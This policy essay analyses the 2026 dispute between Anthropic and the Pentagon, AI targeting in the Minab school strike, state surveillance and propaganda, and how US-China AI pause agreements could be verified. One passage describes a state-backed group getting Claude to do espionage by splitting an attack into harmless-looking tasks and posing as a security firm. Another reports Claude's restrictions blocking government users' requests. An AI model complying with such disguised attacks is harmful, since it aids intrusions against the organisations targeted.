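On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation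 in two courts.

The government set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during a war. He also complained that the company had demanded a say in operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned how the military was using Claude during an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked this last complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

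Michael later said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its bans. If that is accurate, an army would have good reason to want another supplier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes the general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may turn down the government's business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

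Anthropic won in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The law at issue there covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do so, because it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

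On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The relevant law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority decided that this includes the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, however good its motives. The court noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic's inability to alter an installed model did little to help its case, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic trains them.

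Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings are partly compatible because the two laws define the risk differently, but the courts disagree about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit said it was because Anthropic had rejected a contract term, and Hegseth's ultimatum supports that explanation. That explanation does not account for Trump's ban on Claude at civilian agencies, including the one that oversees housing finance, and the ban fits Lin's view better.

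On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has overturned similar rulings before.

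Neither court ruled on whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" does not prove that it planned either. But if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a company that openly limits what the military can do with its model could be labeled a supply risk as well as lose the contract. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

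### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The order gave the military six months to stop using Claude, which was then part of Maven.

Maven is no longer limited to drone footage. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the best-placed unit to strike each target, and suggested how to attack. This cuts planning from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Decoder cites reports that Claude, running in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds.

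That morning a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander for the region, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry linked the strike to an American missile. The school had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. The US military has also confirmed that it used AI tools in the war. These facts are well established, but they do not show what AI contributed to this strike.

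The reports about AI's part rely mostly on unnamed officials. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had still labelled the school a military target. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. CNN's sources said the military had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

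Bloomberg made the strongest claims about the strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), it reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. It also reported that an unpublished Pentagon review blamed old images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

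Others dispute that AI was to blame. Trump initially accused Iran of hitting the school. Semafor's sources said in March that people were at fault, and officials who spoke to The New York Times called the strike "human error", according to Futurism. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software failed. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Amodei says humans make the final decisions in military operations generally, but he does not know what part Claude played in this one, if any. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command, which ran the war, declined to comment on AI's role while the inquiry continued.

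Most of these accounts can be true at once. If software recommends a target from an old database and an officer approves it without checking, the officer has made an error and has also relied too much on the software. AI did not create the problem of outdated data. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the military commonly relied on outdated images, though he also called the strike a failure of basic standards.

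AI may have made that weakness more dangerous by speeding up the choice of targets. If an analyst needs an hour to compare old and new images of a site, checking 1,000 targets takes 125 eight-hour shifts. Maven's records could show whether officers skipped the check because the software had recommended the school, or would have skipped it anyway. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on the school strike in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but they had still not been released in late November.

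### Surveillance, espionage and propaganda

The best-documented case of mass surveillance is in Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities have targeted Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used to enter data into a central computer system. The system flagged people for using too much electricity, avoiding their front door, or having apps such as WhatsApp. According to a leaked police document, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for detention camps. Officials had to type in much of the information by hand. Newer AI could do much of that work, making similar surveillance cheaper to run elsewhere.

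In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations worldwide, and had broken into a few. The hackers divided the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a security company. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented login details. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to check the report. If the report is accurate, the hackers depended on an American company, which noticed them and closed their accounts. No company could cut off a group running an equally good open-weight model in this way.

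In July 2024 the US Justice Department took action against 968 accounts on the social network X that it linked to a Russian influence operation. Many of the accounts posed as Americans. The department said that an employee of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised the development of the AI software that created these fake people, and that an officer of Russia's FSB security service had helped to run the network with the Kremlin's approval. Creating such accounts is easier than persuading people with them. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five covert campaigns that had used its models and found that none had gained a much larger audience as a result.

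### The states' own case

Governments say they need these tools to deter attacks. An army that can quickly find and destroy an invader's ships may prevent an invasion, which is a reasonable argument for Replicator, but a government that can strike quickly may also be tempted to strike first. China defends its policy in Xinjiang as counterterrorism. It had suffered real attacks, including a 2014 knife attack that killed 31 people at a railway station, but they do not justify treating the use of a back door as a sign of terrorism.

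Armies also argue that AI reduces mistakes, because software does not get tired and could check every target against maps of schools and hospitals. Minab partly supports this argument, because public information showed a school at the site. The military could have used AI to look for reasons not to strike as well as for targets.

The accuracy of such software remains uncertain. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and fewer than 30% in bad conditions, while human analysts identified 84%. Maven has probably improved since then. But greater accuracy may not reduce the total number of mistakes. Suppose an army strikes 100 targets a day and gets 2% of them wrong. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets a day, it will hit ten wrong targets a day instead of two. Civilians would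 be better off only if the faster campaign needed far fewer strikes overall.

The remaining argument, that democracies must not leave such tools to their rivals, applies much better to Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons than to its ban on mass surveillance of Americans. If autonomous drones can defeat drones that need a human operator, an army without them may lose. But the Chinese army gains little if the Pentagon cannot watch millions of Americans. The United States does need to catch foreign spies at home, but it can do that by investigating suspects.

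### When a use counts as misuse

The law of war allows armies to kill enemy soldiers, so using AI in a weapon is not misuse in itself. The law requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take practical precautions before they attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that governments must investigate violations by their own forces and compensate the victims.

The Minab strike is hard to classify by these standards. Misuse normally means deliberate harm, and nobody has shown that anyone meant to hit a school, so the strike looks like an accident. But a commander who knowingly skips a check to save time deliberately risks other people's lives. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

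Domestic law sets different and often looser limits. American agencies can lawfully buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons. A promise to use AI only lawfully may therefore still allow the uses that the supplier fears. In China the Communist Party controls the law and the courts, so the legality of a use there is even weaker evidence that it is acceptable.

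Human rights law requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. Espionage is harder to condemn on legal grounds because international law does not clearly forbid it and almost every large state does it.

Someone also has to apply these rules. Anthropic knows Claude's weaknesses better than the Pentagon does, but it is not an elected body. Courts are independent, but they hesitate to interfere in a war. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited the "active military conflict". The UN mission wrote to Washington three times about Minab and got no reply. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court. Congress has the best claim to set limits for the American military, because it is elected and can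 demand secret documents. If it banned the two uses that Anthropic objected to, the ban would bind every supplier, and no company would have to enforce limits on its own customer.

### How far rivalry explains these uses

States spied on people long before AI. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 citizens. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for a US intelligence agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, mainly in the name of fighting terrorism.

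Great-power rivalry best explains foreign propaganda and espionage, including operations that don't use AI. Reuters found that in 2020 and 2021 the US military used hundreds of fake accounts to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine, partly to counter China's growing influence. States already had a motive for such campaigns, and AI makes them cheaper to run.

Great-power rivalry explains why militaries build AI tools better than it explains how they use them, because a tool built to deter one country can be used in wars with others. The Pentagon set up Maven in 2017 to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but first used it against the Islamic State, a terrorist group. Nine years later it used Maven against Iran, which is not a competitor in AI.

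Great-power rivalry explains very little about the surveillance in Xinjiang, where the Communist Party wanted to control its own citizens. It is also mostly missing from Michael's memo, which is about who controls a military system and whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. If the United States and China stopped competing, both governments would probably spend less on autonomous weapons, but the police in Xinjiang would have no reason to end their surveillance.

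## Whether rival states can agree on limits and check them

Most plans for slowing AI down safely depend on an agreement between the United States and China. Neither country would keep to one for long without a way to check that the other was complying.

### What inspectors could count

An agreement could limit how many AI chips each country runs, how much compute goes into training a model, what the finished models can do, or what people use them for. Each limit is generally harder to check than the one before.

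Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count because very few companies make them, and a large data centre needs a power supply that is hard to hide. Training runs are hard to see from outside the building, but inspectors can compare the computing time a data centre had available with the time its records account for. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If its records account for only 15 million, inspectors can ask how the other 6.6 million were used.

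*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, two rival states would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its compute and let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres. Each would train AI only in audited data centres and open its research to the other.

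New methods are much harder to detect than chips. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that outsiders can rarely detect a new algorithm, and that a company can say it has slowed down while continuing to improve its models in private. If a secret method halves the compute needed to reach some ability, a limit on compute becomes half as strict, even if no one hides any chips. Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a finished model is being used for, since the same chips can run it to answer customers' questions, design a better model or attack a foreign network.

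The Fudan researchers add that frontier AI is starting to be used in places where foreign inspectors would be unwelcome. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The researchers also object that no agreement could cover thousands of start-ups and university laboratories. This is less of a problem for now, because hardly any of them have the compute to build a frontier model.

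### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Inspectors can miss some things as long as they find serious cheating while the other country can still respond. Gan's model estimates how much time they would have.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap in ability each month. At first, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it each month and must rely more on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

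In a simpler version where the follower's own research has a constant speed, the catch-up time is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times the lead, where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, catching up takes as long as the lead. If diffusion provides 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the lead. Amodei's rule that a slowdown should last no longer than the lead would then be too strict for a leader whose rival mostly copies. But nobody has measured the 12-month figure. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion it implies.

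### When slowing down alone adds risk

In the model, the chance of a catastrophe (a disastrous failure or a loss of control) is 80% if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29% if the leader stops for 12 months at the start and continues its safety research, even though the follower keeps racing.

Some milder rules increase the overall risk of catastrophe. Capping the monthly risk from the leader's AI lowers the chance that this AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored. But when the follower is racing, the cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. Requiring researchers to use only models that are some months old raises it from 80% to 87%. Amodei has suggested a rule of this kind, in which developers would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

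Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous. The less careful follower can then catch up, so that two extremely capable systems pose a risk. Spreading the delay over the whole period works much better. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on making AI more capable and 25% on safety throughout, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 41%.

These results assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the race has a 99% chance of catastrophe, and the two rules no longer do harm but barely help, leaving the chance at 99% and 97%.

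### How long an agreement lasts

Gan considers an agreement in which both countries stop making AI more capable for 36 months but continue their safety research. He values the outcome for each country at 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time. If the other country does find out in time, it starts developing again and both get 1.0.

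If inspectors catch a cheating state in time with probability q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This is less than the 2.5 a state gets from complying when q is above 32%, so fairly modest inspections can deter cheating.

The longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a secret project. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a project that starts later runs on more chips and goes faster. The gap in ability looks the same throughout, but the follower could close it in 8.61 months if it started one year into the pause, and in 5.74 months if it started after two. Inspectors must therefore work harder to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time, and the agreement gives each country a gain of only 1.5 to spend on inspection.

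| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. By month 24, both countries would do better by racing.

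Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, when too little of the pause is left for a cheater to catch up. If the cost doubles, the countries never agree. If the agreement also commits the follower to matching the leader's safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, because keeping it is safer and therefore worth more. But if the leader needs two months to restart its research after catching a cheater, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

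Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far longer than any of these catch-up times. But the catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing the number of chips as well would keep it at 12 months. Chips are also the easiest thing to count. But under a freeze, both countries would have to give up new chips for their factories and hospitals too.

The model also implies that rivals with equal compute find it harder to agree. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from the leader catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement is then possible at the original cost of monitoring. An American advantage in chips would make a pause easier to police, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that China would accept a deal that kept it in second place.

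### A scenario, not a forecast

Gan stresses that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the danger of racing again from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chose the values 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0 for illustration.

Other assumptions give very different dates. The values above assume that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, half the figure in the rest of the paper. At 80%, a leader that caught a rival cheating would rather stay behind than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The agreement could then work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after some safety research had made racing less deadly. Negotiators should therefore ignore the 18.9 months and remember that two countries can keep the same gap between their models while losing the time they would need to respond to cheating.

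The model may also make deterrence look too easy. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A government that feared foreign domination would want a much better chance of catching a cheat. By the model's formula, a 90% chance at the start of the pause would cost about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to either side.

Inspections also carry security risks, which the model leaves out. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves a country is complying can also weaken its security. An inspector who learns how a data centre works could pass on its trade secrets or help plan an attack on it.

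### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs, then attack its data centres with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. Because every country would expect this, none would try to build such an AI. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

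A policy of threatening sabotage is attractive because it does not rely on trust. The United States and China already spy on each other and can break into each other's networks, so some threat exists whether or not anyone adopts the policy.

The main objection is that nobody knows at what point a rival's AI project would warrant an attack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers. A government might strike too late or attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake, and an attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war. Sabotage also works poorly against stolen or copied model weights, which a country can keep in many places.

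A verified agreement has a different weakness, because inspectors might miss a hidden project or a secret algorithm. But inspectors can look again if they make a mistake, while a government cannot undo bombing the wrong building. Inspections would also make a mistaken attack less likely, because each side would know more about what the other was doing. The threat of sabotage is therefore better as a last resort behind an agreement than as a replacement for one.

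### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have not begun to negotiate anything like a verified pause. When Trump visited China in May, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks planned for September would be the two countries' first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

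During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but cites analysts who said the new working groups could stop disputes from getting worse.

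Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would tell the other. Even so, some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list of results calls it AI.

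Bessent said in November that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

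China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a military agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same meetings, saying it could hold back innovation.

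Even Bessent's version was ambiguous, because he spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone could choose its own target under the narrower wording, as long as a person had ordered the operation, but not under the broader one. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

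The understanding would also be very hard to check. The same drone can need an operator's approval or not, depending on its software, and an army could change that software on the first day of a war. The understanding may still be useful if it leads officers on both sides to discuss how they would respond to a mistaken attack by an automated system.

### Wider rules and who would write them

China has proposed international AI rules almost every year. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan to help poorer countries build AI skills in 2024, and a 13-point action plan in 2025. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the global South, according to Asia Times.

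Many Americans see these proposals as a way for China to win markets. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that if other countries adopt Chinese standards, Chinese models will be easier to export and American companies will face higher costs. They also think that Beijing's idea of safety is mainly about protecting its own regime. CAICT's safety benchmark, for example, covers "sensitive politics" such as territorial claims. But Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to help write the rules, because staying away would leave that work to China.

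The suspicion is mutual. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared falling behind, and that they expected more American controls. The Commerce Department did tighten its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better place to seek agreement than a group made up only of democracies. But it works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken a strong text, and Trump had opposed global rules 11 days earlier.

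Of the compact's four subjects, disclosure and independent checks matter most for a later agreement on limits. Countries that had agreed on what counts as an incident, and let outsiders test their companies' models, would have less to work out if they negotiated a pause. Human oversight is easier to accept, since Xi and Bessent have both endorsed some version of it, but it commits a government to little until someone defines it.

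### Which agreements would reduce misuse

A pause would only stop misuse from getting worse, because criminals would keep the open-weight models they already have. If the pause covered only the most capable closed models, open-weight developers would catch up within months, so it would have to cover open models too. Defenders would then have time to fix the weaknesses that existing models can find.

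The threat of sabotage would do almost nothing to deter criminals. It targets a few huge projects, while a gang can run a downloaded model on rented computers in a dozen countries.

The military understanding concerns misuse by states, but a human decision is not always a safeguard. If a person made the final choice in the Minab school strike, as Petraeus believes, Bessent's rule would have allowed it. A requirement to check recent images before attacking would have been more useful. None of these agreements would restrict a government's use of AI to watch its own citizens.

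An incident channel between the United States and China could help reduce misuse if it covered crimes as well as accidents. If an American company found that a gang was using a Chinese open model to attack hospitals, the US government could tell the Chinese government which model was used and how the attack worked. The Chinese developer could then make its next model harder to misuse in that way. A rule requiring each side to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights would also give the other side time to protect its networks.

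### Sharing safeguards without a wider deal

Rivals can cooperate against criminals while disagreeing about almost everything else. According to the Chinese list of September's results, American and Chinese drug agencies had together solved several cases and caught dozens of suspects. In Shenzhen, Xi also praised their cooperation against telephone and online fraud. AI-enabled fraud would be a natural next subject for the same agencies, and they would not have to settle the dispute over chips first.

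Some safeguards are easy to share because they give a rival's army very little help. These include better ways of training models to refuse dangerous requests, and lists of DNA sequences that laboratories should refuse to make for strangers, if experts in both countries already know those sequences. Reports of unfixed software weaknesses are much riskier to share, because a government that receives one could use it for espionage. It would be safer to send the report to the software's maker and tell the other government once a fix is available.

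Tests of open-weight models could be the most useful subject for an agreement, because they largely solve the problem of checking compliance. If both countries promised not to let their companies publish a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, each could check by downloading and testing the other's models, without sending inspectors into data centres. But this would reveal a breach only after the weights were public. To prevent one, developers would have to give both countries' testers access some weeks before release.

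Chinese testing of closed American models would be harder to arrange. Anthropic does not serve Chinese-owned companies, so Chinese testers have less access to its models than Americans have to Chinese ones. China might reasonably ask for something in return, such as test results from an institute that both sides trust.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much sharing safety research could reduce the risk of loss of control, but it leaves out misuse. In one scenario, the leader pauses for 12 months, and its success does not end the danger from the follower's AI. The chance of catastrophe is then 94% if the follower relies on its own safety research, but 47% if it also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. These figures are as uncertain as the rest of the scenario, but the leader could offer its research without waiting for a treaty.
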